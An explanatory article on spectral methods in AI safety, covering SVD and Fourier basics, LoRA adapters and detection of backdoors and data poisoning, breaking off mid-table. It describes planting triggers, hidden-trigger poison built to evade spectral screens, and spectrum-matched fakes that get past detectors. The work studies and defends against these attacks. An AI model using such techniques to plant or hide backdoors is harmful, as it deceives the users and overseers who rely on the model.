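# Spectral and frequency-domain methods in AI safety research

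## Two kinds of spectrum and the safety tasks they serve

Spectral methods split a complicated object into simple components and measure how strong each component is. The list of strengths is the object's spectrum. For a matrix, which is a rectangular table of numbers, the standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD). For a signal, such as a sound recording or a row of pixels, the standard tool is the Fourier transform, which rewrites the signal as a sum of waves.

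AI safety researchers use spectral and frequency-domain methods to look for things that a model's everyday behaviour does not reveal. They search training sets for examples that an attacker has tampered with, measure what kind of detail an image classifier relies on, work out the procedure that a small network has learned, and inspect a model's weights for hidden behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from small models, so these uses may not all work on the largest ones.

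### Networks, adapters and backdoors

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a weight matrix (a table of learned numbers), adds a learned vector, and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples.

An input's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations that the layer produces for it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the working assumption of much research on network internals, which is that a concept such as furriness corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the further a representation extends along that direction, the more prominent furriness is in the input. Networks seem to store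 more concepts than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. Looking for concepts in individual neurons therefore tends to fail, and methods that look for directions are more likely to find them.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the base model, further on a narrower set of data. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight change, ΔW. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, which is expensive in a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base weights $W_0$ and trains a small add-on, the adapter, made of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer with an adapter computes

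$$y = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter, where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, trains 131,072. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning on the language model GPT-3.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, word or phrase. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. They needed as few as 250 mislabelled images carrying a small mark, a poisoning rate (ε) of 5% of the class. The classifiers kept their usual accuracy of 92–93% on clean test images, but they put close to 90% of the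 marked test images into the class the attacker had picked. This percentage is called the attack success rate.

Attackers can also plant backdoors in adapters, because people download them from strangers on public sites such as Hugging Face Hub. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears.

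Most detectors give each case a suspicion score, and two numbers describe how well the detector works. The AUC is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two bad adapters score 0.9 and 0.6, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad adapter scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, which is one in three here if the threshold is 0.5. Even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds when bad cases are rare. On a site with 10,000 adapters, ten of them bad, a rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms and at most ten real finds.

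### Splitting a matrix

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually turns it as well as stretching it. Some square matrices have special directions that they only stretch. Such a direction is an eigenvector, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix sends (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, −2) to (3, −6), so its eigenvalues are 5 and 3. The two directions are not perpendicular, so the components overlap and their strengths do not separate cleanly. Only square matrices have eigenvalues, so most tables of data have none.

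The SVD gets round both problems by using one set of directions for inputs and another for outputs. It finds perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length one whose outputs are also perpendicular: $Av_i = \sigma_i u_i$. The $v$'s and $u$'s are the singular vectors, and the stretching factors $\sigma_i$, listed from largest to smallest, are the singular values. The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works this same matrix by hand:

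1. Multiply the transpose of $A$ (its rows and columns swapped) by $A$. The result has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25).
2. Find the eigenvectors of that product. They are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with eigenvalues 45 and 5. Rescaled to length one, they are $v_1$ and $v_2$.
3. Take square roots of the eigenvalues. The singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24.
4. Apply $A$ to each $v$. The outputs point along (1, 3) and (−3, 1), which give $u_1$ and $u_2$.

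Multiplying each output direction by its input direction and its singular value splits the matrix in two:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each piece has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of $A$, which is 50, so the larger piece accounts for 45/50, or 90%, of the total. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 can have at most 16 non-zero singular values, however big the matrix it modifies.

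Singular values are also much less sensitive than eigenvalues to small changes in a matrix. The same chapter gives the example of a 4-by-4 matrix with 1, 2 and 3 just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are all zero, although the matrix doesn't send every vector to zero, and its singular values are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Changing the bottom-left entry from 0 to 1/60,000 moves all four eigenvalues to a distance of 1/10 from zero, but changes only the smallest singular value, from 0 to 1/60,000.

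Each row of a data table might hold the representation of one training example. If we subtract the average row from every row, the top singular vector (the input direction that goes with the largest singular value) is the direction in which the examples differ most.

### Splitting a signal

The frequency of a wave is the number of full cycles it completes over a given stretch. The discrete Fourier transform takes $N$ equally spaced samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ and returns $N$ coefficients:

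$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

The exponential represents a cosine and a sine that each complete $k$ cycles over the $N$ samples. Multiplying the signal by these waves at each sample and adding the products gives the coefficient for $k$. A large coefficient means the signal contains a lot of that frequency.

Chatzilygeroudis, in *Signal & Systems*, uses the sequence (1, 0, −1, 0) as an example. Its second and fourth samples are zero, so only the other two contribute:

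- $X_0 = 1 - 1 = 0$
- $X_1 = 1 + 1 = 2$
- $X_2 = 1 - 1 = 0$
- $X_3 = 1 + 1 = 2$

The amplitudes are 0, 2, 0, 2. For real-valued signals the coefficient at $N-k$ always mirrors the one at $k$, so the two 2s describe a single wave, a cosine that completes one cycle in four samples. The transform loses no information, since running the sum in reverse and dividing by $N$ returns the original four numbers. Some courses divide by $N$ in the forward formula instead, as MIT's *Discrete Fourier Transform* (2025) does, which would give 0, ½, 0, ½.

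An image has frequencies in two directions. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. *Frequency Bias Matters* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates them by transforming the image to the frequency domain, keeping only the coefficients within a chosen distance of zero frequency, and transforming back, which produces a blurred image. Transforming the discarded coefficients back on their own produces the fine detail.

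### Why the choice of basis matters

A basis is the set of components into which one splits an object. Researchers use both the SVD and the Fourier transform in the hope that, in the right basis, what they are looking for will be concentrated in a few large components rather than spread across all of them. For example, *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications* finds that the Fourier transform of 64 samples of a suitable sinusoid has two non-zero coefficients and 62 that are zero up to rounding error.

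But the wrong basis hides patterns just as effectively. The single spike in the sequence (1, 0, 0, 0) is obvious from the samples, but the Fourier coefficients are 1, 1, 1, 1, so a plot of the spectrum shows only a flat line.

When Tran and colleagues plotted 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images in several ways, both the layer and the direction affected whether the two groups separated. The top singular vector of the raw pixels did not separate them, because ordinary photographs vary so much that they hide the poison's mark. In the network's learned representations, the lengths of the two groups' vectors overlapped substantially, and a random direction did not separate them either. The top singular vector of the representations separated them clearly, and the spectral signature method for screening data is based on this result.

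The SVD computes its basis from the object being analyzed, whereas the Fourier basis is fixed in advance, so the analyst has to judge whether it suits the data. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Spectral methods* with strings of zeros and ones, which sine waves fit poorly. The natural components for these strings are parities, which record whether a chosen group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The parity of the whole string corresponds to the highest frequency because it changes whenever any single bit flips.

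The two families sometimes coincide. If each row of a square matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front, then Fourier waves are singular vectors of that matrix. Addition modulo a number wraps round in the same way, and Fourier components appear in small networks that have learned it.

### Two meanings of "frequency bias"

Researchers use "frequency bias" for two different things, which *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) calls image frequency and function frequency.

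Image-frequency analysis examines whether a trained classifier relies on coarse shape (low frequencies) or fine detail (high frequencies). Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure this by calculating how much the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly, then taking the Fourier transform of the result. They found that the preferred frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so classifiers do not favour fine detail as a general rule. On images that differ mainly in texture, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied mostly on a few low-frequency components, even though the higher-frequency ones predicted the correct answer better. Removing the low-frequency components from both training and test images raised accuracy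 by up to 10%.

Function frequency describes how fast the network's output changes as its input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. This tendency to fit slowly varying functions first is called spectral bias.

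A model that depends on high image frequencies can still have a low function frequency. One example is a classifier that scores pictures by how much of a fine stripe pattern they contain. The stripes are a high image frequency, but the score rises smoothly as they fade in.

Liu and colleagues rely on both meanings in their argument about detectors of AI-generated faces. The detectors pick up on high-frequency traces left by one image generator and then fail on images from another. To explain why longer training makes this worse, they cite the finding that networks fit low frequencies first. That finding is about functions and does not by itself imply that a detector will learn the coarse parts of an image before the fine ones, so the link has to be measured. Their experiment does fit the explanation, since a small detector got better at catching unfamiliar fakes for about six passes through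 the data and then got markedly worse. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also found an empirical link, since their CIFAR-10 networks most readily learned functions that vary along the low image frequencies common in photographs.

Even the tendency of networks to learn slow functions first may be a special case. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that, for very deep networks in a simplified regime, training favours the dataset's top singular vectors. On a toy dataset these vectors are Fourier waves, and shifting the frequency content of the features made the network learn waves near a chosen frequency before the slow ones.

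### What each task needs

The safety uses differ most in what the investigator must have. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues point out that sites hosting adapters rarely have the original training data, and that running thousands of adapters on test inputs is slow and of little use if nobody knows the trigger. They therefore analyze only the weights.

| Task | Training data | Running the model | Weights | Trusted base model |
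|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening training data for poison | Yes | Yes, to read representations | No, if the representations are available | No |
| Testing which image frequencies a classifier uses | No, but test images | Yes | Only for gradient-based tests | No |
| Recovering a small network's algorithm | No, but the full range of inputs helps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Looking for Fourier structure in a language model | No | Yes | Usually | No |
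| Judging a model from its own weight spectrum | No | No | Yes | No |
| Finding what fine-tuning added, from ΔW | No | Only to test the findings | Yes | Yes |
| Classifying LoRA adapters | No, but labelled example adapters | No | The adapter's only | Assumed |

The last row is marked "assumed" because an adapter is itself a weight change. Screening the adapter does not protect against a backdoor in the base model.

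### Four tests for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable current general-purpose models. Whether a spectral method is useful on them depends on how much access to the model it needs, whether it scales, whether its results can be checked, and whether it withstands an adaptive attacker.

A developer has access to the weights and training data of its own model, but an outsider often has neither and can only send inputs and read outputs. Beckmann and Queloz note that OpenAI has not disclosed even the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A method that needs weights may therefore be available to a model's developer but not to outside auditors.

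The full Fourier transform of an image classifier as a function of its input is too large to compute, even for small images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and trying just two values for each would take 2³⁰⁷² runs of the classifier, a figure with 925 digits. Belis and colleagues describe the same obstacle for large models in general, whose Fourier spectra researchers mostly study indirectly. The singular values of an adapter take far less computation. For rank 16, a standard shortcut reduces the problem to a 16-by-16 matrix, whatever the size of the layer. However, ease of computation does not establish whether a pattern found in a small model also exists in a large one.

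In experiments, researchers can easily check their results because they planted the backdoor themselves. Tran and colleagues could delete the suspect images, retrain, and see whether the trigger still worked. Retraining a frontier model to test a suspicion is rarely practical, and if the trigger is unknown, it isn't clear what to test. An alternative is to intervene on the model. Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction was labeled correctly, and there is no comparable evidence for a singular vector that someone has merely found suggestive.

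Many published results do not consider adaptive attackers, who know the detection method and design their attacks to avoid it. The adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on its test adapters, but the paper assumes that attackers do not account for the detector. Such evasion already exists in image forensics, where Liu and colleagues adjust the spectrum of a fake image to match that of real photographs. The altered fakes can get past detectors that the attacker has never had access to.

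## Screening training data for poisoned examples

Developers often train models on data they did not collect, such as images from the web or labels from paid contributors. Anyone who can add examples to such a dataset can plant a backdoor without directly altering the model. Tran and colleagues designed their spectral signature method for this situation. They assume that the attacker can see the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but that the defender trains the model. The defender does not know the trigger or the class the attacker chose, and has no examples known to be clean.

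### The procedure

In the standard attack, the attacker takes pictures of one class, say planes, adds a small mark to each, and labels them as another class, say birds. The bird class then holds two groups, real birds and marked planes. The defender tries to pull them apart as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Take every example with one label and record the network's representation $r_i$ of it at a chosen layer.
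3. Subtract the average representation $\bar r$ from each.
4. Compute the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting table.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i = ((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v)^2$, its squared distance from the average along $v$.
6. Remove the top 1.5ε share of the scores, where ε is the highest poisoning rate the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

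The defender uses the first network, which has the backdoor, only to produce representations and then discards it. Step 5 squares the projections because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the poisoned examples' projections may be strongly positive or strongly negative.

Choosing which layer to analyze is harder than it looks. Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last block of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, because removing poisoned examples worked best there on average. They could measure this only because they had planted the poison themselves. A defender can't choose the layer that way, although many of the later layers also worked.

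The other is ε, the defender's estimate of how many images are poisoned. With 5,000 real birds and 250 marked planes, the procedure removes 375 images, including at least 125 real birds. It also removes 375 images from each of the nine clean classes, for a total of at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the dataset. Guessing too low is worse. If the attacker has added 500 images and the defender expects 250, at least 125 poisoned images survive. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that 125 images with a one-pixel mark were enough to plant a backdoor that worked on 63% of triggered test images. A more recent defence, *SCRUB-FL* (2026), flags examples whose scores are far above the average instead of removing a fixed share. The defender doesn't have to guess ε but must still choose a threshold for the scores.

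### Why the top singular vector can point at the poison

Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation differs from the average clean one by a vector Δ. The average of the whole class then lies ε‖Δ‖ away from the clean average and (1−ε)‖Δ‖ away from the poisoned one. Squaring these distances and weighting each by the size of its group gives the variance that the gap between the groups creates:

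$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\|\Delta\|^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2\|\Delta\|^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2.$$

A covariance matrix records the variance of a group of points in every direction. The matrix for the whole class is the weighted average of the matrices for the two groups, plus a term for the gap between them:

$$C_{\text{class}} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top + \varepsilon\,C_{\text{poison}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,C_{\text{clean}}.$$

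The gap term, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$, has rank one. It adds the most variance along $\Delta$ and none in directions orthogonal to it. The top singular vector points in the direction of largest variance, so when the gap term is large enough, this vector turns towards $\Delta$ and the poisoned examples have large projections onto it.

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about how big is big enough. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let ε be below 1/2. If

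$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold exists such that less than a share ε of the clean examples score above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones score below it.

The first half of the proof shows that $v$ must point roughly along Δ. The variance in the direction of Δ is at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², and the variance along $v$ can't be smaller, since $v$ has the largest of all. But the variance along $v$ is also at most σ² plus whatever the gap contributes in that direction. Hence

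$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 \le \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2.$$

The lemma's condition means σ² is at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. Substituting this bound and using ε < 1/2 gives $(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\|\Delta\|^2$, so the averages of the two groups are at least 2σ/√ε apart along $v$.

The second half uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/k² of any distribution with finite variance lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most a fraction ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean along $v$. The gap between the two means is at least twice that distance, so the groups hardly overlap. The scores are measured from the mean of the whole class rather than the mean of the clean examples, but for small ε these are close together and the poisoned examples get the higher scores.

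The lemma does not rule out a cut that removes many clean birds and misses some poisoned planes. With 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, a share ε of the clean images is about as many images as the poison itself. However, the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real representations may be much easier to separate.

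### A two-dimensional example

In a simple case, the representations have two coordinates, and the clean and poisoned examples both have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The poisoned fraction ε is 0.05, and the attacker's mark shifts the poisoned examples along the second axis only. Since ε(1−ε) is 0.0475, a shift of 10 adds 0.0475 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance along that axis, and a shift of 6 adds 0.0475 × 36 = 1.71.

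| Shift along second axis | ε | Variance, first axis | Variance, second axis | Direction of top vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 4 | 5.75 | Second axis, towards the poison |
| 6 | 0.05 | 4 | 2.71 | First axis, ordinary variation |
| 6 | 0.10 | 4 | 4.24 | Second axis, towards the poison |

In the first case, the clean examples lie within a few units of the class average along the top vector and the poisoned ones about 9.5 units away, so removing the examples with the highest scores removes the poisoned ones.

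The procedure fails completely in the second case because it uses only the first axis, where the poisoned and clean examples have the same average and spread. If 50 of 1,000 examples are poisoned and the defender removes the top 75, about four of those 75 will be poisoned, the same as in a random draw. Along the second axis, the poisoned examples lie six standard deviations from the clean ones, and a plot would show two separate clumps. Rescaling the axes so that the clean examples vary equally along both, a step known as whitening, would expose this shift.

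In the third case, doubling the amount of poison, ε, nearly doubles the extra variance, which makes the shift of 6 detectable. Using less poison therefore makes an attack somewhat harder to detect, but the attacker must still use enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

The example also shows that the lemma is conservative. It requires a squared shift of at least 6 × 4/0.05 = 480, or a shift of about 22, but here any shift above 8 turns the top vector towards the poison.

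### The CIFAR-10 experiments

A one-pixel mark changes only three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. The same score computed on raw pixels missed the poison, even when Tran and colleagues kept the mark in the same place by turning off the random flips and shifts normally used in training. The mark has a much larger effect inside a trained network. A marked plane still looks like a plane, so the mark is the only thing in the picture that supports the label "bird", and training strengthens the network's response to it.

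Adding marked planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding marked cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The second-largest rose by only 8% and 16%, respectively. These two backdoors were harder to plant than most, and Tran and colleagues write that 250 poisoned images were too few but 500 were enough.

These figures can be used to check the lemma on real data. The marked planes moved the average of the bird class by 6.19, which should equal ε‖Δ‖. The shift fits 500 poisoned images and is too large for 250, so ε is 500/5,500, or 1/11, and ‖Δ‖² is about 4,600. The largest clean variance is 1,194²/5,000, or about 285, so the lemma requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 6 × 285 × 11, or about 18,800. The actual value is about a quarter of that, yet Tran and colleagues report a clear separation, so the method's success in these experiments does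 not depend on the lemma's guarantee.

The main experiments used 18 backdoors. The mark was a single pixel, an X or an L, and its position and colour varied. The table below shows six of these backdoors, each with 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. The last column is the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake.

| Target class | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
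|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Screening removed all the poisoned examples for nine of the 18 backdoors at this poisoning rate. After retraining, the attack success rate for all 18 was within 1.5 percentage points of the clean network's rate, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%.

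The screen missed the most poisoned images when the backdoor was weakest, perhaps because a network that responds less strongly to the mark also separates the marked images less. The images it missed did little harm here, since a defender only has to remove enough poisoned images that the rest can't plant the backdoor. Hayase and colleagues put that threshold at around 64 images for a one-pixel mark, and the worst case in the table left 57.

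Tran and colleagues also tried to make the method fail by using more varied clean images. They merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added marked cars to it. The screen still removed every marked car. When they added marked pets to the car class instead, at most six poisoned images remained.

Later tests by other groups have been less favourable. Hayase and colleagues planted their own one-pixel backdoor in CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images, screening and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4%, but with 250 the rate fell only from 89% to 88%. We would expect this difference from the two-dimensional example if the mark lies in a direction of low variance.

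*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) re-tested the method in eight CIFAR-10 set-ups, measuring how often the retrained network classified triggered images correctly. A clean result would be about 86%. The method brought accuracy back to about 85% in two set-ups and to between 72% and 83% in three, but accuracy stayed at 31% or below in the other three. Mądry is an author of both this paper and the original one, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation for the low scores. For source code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual settings were not the best in more than two-thirds of attack scenarios.

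### Poison that does not stand out

An attacker can also try to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean examples. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), the poisoned images carry correct labels and no visible trigger. To make one, the attacker starts with an image from the target class and changes each pixel by less than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, to bring the image's representation as close as possible to that of a source-class image with the trigger pasted on. To a person, the altered image still looks like an ordinary member of the target class. A network trained on enough such images learns to treat the trigger as a sign of that class, although the trigger never appears in the training data.

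Saha and colleagues tested this on ten random pairs of categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they trained a classifier to tell the two categories apart, using 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. The classifiers got 98% of ordinary images right but only 44% of source-class images with the trigger.

The spectral screen then removed the 135 highest-scoring examples out of 900. It was given the poisoned class, which a real defender wouldn't know. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the 135 removed examples was poisoned. In the other two, 55 and 8 were.

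Saha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of separation, and their plot of the representations shows the poisoned images close to the clean target images. If the groups overlap, Δ is too small to turn the top vector, which then follows some ordinary difference between clean images. Overlap can't fully explain the result, though, because picking 135 of the 900 images at random would catch about 15 poisoned ones, and catching none in eight pairs is far too unlikely to be luck. The poisoned images must have been closer to the class average along the top vector than many of the clean images. This would happen if they varied less than the clean images in that direction, and a rule that removes the most extreme examples would then keep them more often than random removal would.

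The set-up also favoured the attacker. Saha and colleagues started from an existing network, AlexNet, and retrained only its last layer. The layers that produce the representations stayed fixed, so training could not strengthen their response to the poison, which is the mechanism Tran and colleagues rely on. The attacker had also tuned the poisoned images against those layers. When Saha and colleagues tuned the poison against an earlier layer and retrained the last three, the attack was weaker. The classifier got 65% of triggered images right, compared with 50% when they retrained only the last layer. They report no spectral screening for that version, so it is unclear how much of the screening's failure comes from the frozen layers.

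The correct labels probably did not cause the screen to fail. In the two set-ups where Khaddaj and colleagues saw it work best, the attacks also used correct labels, but the trigger was visible in the training images.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude more generally that no method can detect backdoors without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, and the trained network then tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. Pictures of cats in hats could plausibly appear in a clean dataset. An attacker may not even need to add anything. In CIFAR-10, antlers already push a classifier towards "deer", so they work as a trigger in a dataset that nobody has tampered with. Nothing in the data distinguishes a planted feature like the hat from a natural one like the antlers. Spectral screening assumes that poisoned examples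 separate from clean ones in the network's representations, and an attacker who knows this can try to prevent that separation.

### Comparison with activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) makes the same assumption but uses more than one direction. For each label, the method takes the representations from the last hidden layer and reduces each to ten numbers. It then sorts them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of central points.

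K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poison. The most reliable test that Chen and colleagues found was to train a new network without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. If the group was labeled "bird", the new network should classify any real birds as birds, but it should recognize marked planes as planes. A faster test is to compare the sizes of the two groups. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

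At a 10% poisoning rate, clustering the learned representations correctly sorted 99.97% of images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Clustering the raw pixels correctly sorted only 58.6%, so the learned representations were essential here too. The method also made no errors on film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review labelled as negative.

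Clustering uses ten numbers, so it can detect a separation that lies off the top singular vector. However, poisoned and clean examples must be distinct enough for k-means to separate them instead of splitting the class along some natural division. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where their representations do not separate well. In the test by Hayase and colleagues with 500 one-pixel poisoned images, the attack success rate was 82% after clustering and 0.4% after the spectral screen. But their version of clustering removed a random selection from the suspect group instead of the whole group, which put it at a disadvantage.

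*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) is the newest direct comparison. The poisoning rate is a share of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so 10% means 5,000 poisoned images in a class that started with 5,000 clean ones. The spectral score had an AUC of 0.93 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 0.81 at 5% and 0.55 at 10%. At the same rates, clustering caught 92%, 96% and 0% of the poisoned images.

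Most of the early drop in the spectral score comes from how Tamang calculates it. Each image gets a percentile rank within its own class, but the AUC compares images across all ten classes. The highest-scoring images in a clean class therefore rank as high as the poisoned images, whatever the detector does. Even a perfect ordering of the poisoned class would give AUCs of only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The detector did well at 1% and 5%, where its results are close to those maximums.

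The spectral method did fail at 10%. Tamang doesn't explain why, but the failure follows from the geometry. When half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it and squared distance can't separate them. The lemma excludes this case by requiring ε below 1/2. Clustering failed because Tamang's version ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its class, a rule meant to prevent false alarms. Even with that rule, it flagged 3% or more of the images in two of five runs on clean data. In practice, an attack this heavy would be easy to spot without either method, because the poisoned class has more than twice as many images as any other.

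Both methods use representations from a trained network. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead record the network's error on each example during training. They keep the part of each error curve after it has levelled off and convert it into a frequency spectrum. The curves of clean and poisoned examples overlap heavily, but their spectra separate much better. A clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups in advance then identifies the poisoned examples as outliers.

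This removes the need to guess the poisoning rate and also works for models that predict a number instead of a class. Across their tests, Gao and colleagues caught at least 95.5% of poisoned examples with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that rate would mean discarding about 300 clean images, compared with the 3,500 that the 2018 procedure discards when it removes 375 images from every class.

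## Adapting the data screen to text, code and very little poison

The spectral signature method suits image classifiers with a fixed set of labels, when an attacker has poisoned several per cent of one class. Models that write text or code have no classes to screen one at a time, and an attacker may need far less poison to plant a backdoor in them. To use the method on such models, a defender must decide which model and layer to take representations from, whether to rescale them first, how many singular vectors to use, and how much data to remove.

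### Whitening the representations

In the two-dimensional example, the 2018 method missed a shift of 6 because the data varied more along the other axis. Whitening divides each direction by the standard deviation of the clean examples along it. The clean variances were 4 and 1, so halving the first coordinate makes both equal to 1. The poison still raises the variance along the second axis to 2.71, so the top singular vector now turns towards that axis.

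But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening by the covariance of the whole class, poison included, would make the variance 1 along both axes and erase the very excess that the method looks for. In SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, an algorithm whose result a small share of corrupted points cannot move far. The procedure for one class is:

1. Project the representations onto their top $k$ singular vectors.
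2. Estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean examples robustly.
3. Rescale every example: $\tilde r_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(r_i - \hat\mu)$.
4. Score the rescaled examples and remove those with the highest scores, as many as the 2018 method would.

Step 1 includes a projection because the number of examples needed for robust estimation grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the length of each representation. The representations in the CIFAR-10 tests have 4,096 numbers, so with ε = 5%, robust estimation would need nearly seven billion examples before constant factors, but each class has about 5,000.

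If $k$ is too small, the projection can discard the direction that separates the poison. If $k$ is too large, the projection includes directions where clean examples have extreme values that distort the estimate. Across the attacks that Hayase and colleagues tried, $k = 20$ removed 76.5% of the poison on average and none in the worst case, while $k = 100$ removed 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case. They run the screen for many values of $k$, whiten the data each time by the covariance of the remaining examples, and keep the $k$ that gives the highest average score. A high average suggests that the removed examples lie far outside the rest. This rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and at least 87.1% in every case. The same average identified the poisoned class in every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time, so the defender doesn't have to discard images from the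 other nine classes.

The score in step 4 is a compromise between an example's squared length and its squared projection onto the top singular vector. It counts every direction but gives more weight to those where the whitened variance is still high. Of 500 one-pixel images, scoring by the projection alone left 118 in the data, scoring by the squared length left three, and the combined score left none.

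The table gives attack success rates after retraining on CIFAR-10. In the split attacks, the attacker spreads the poison over several directions by putting a different pixel on each part of the poisoned set, then shows all the pixels together at test time.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | 2018 method | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
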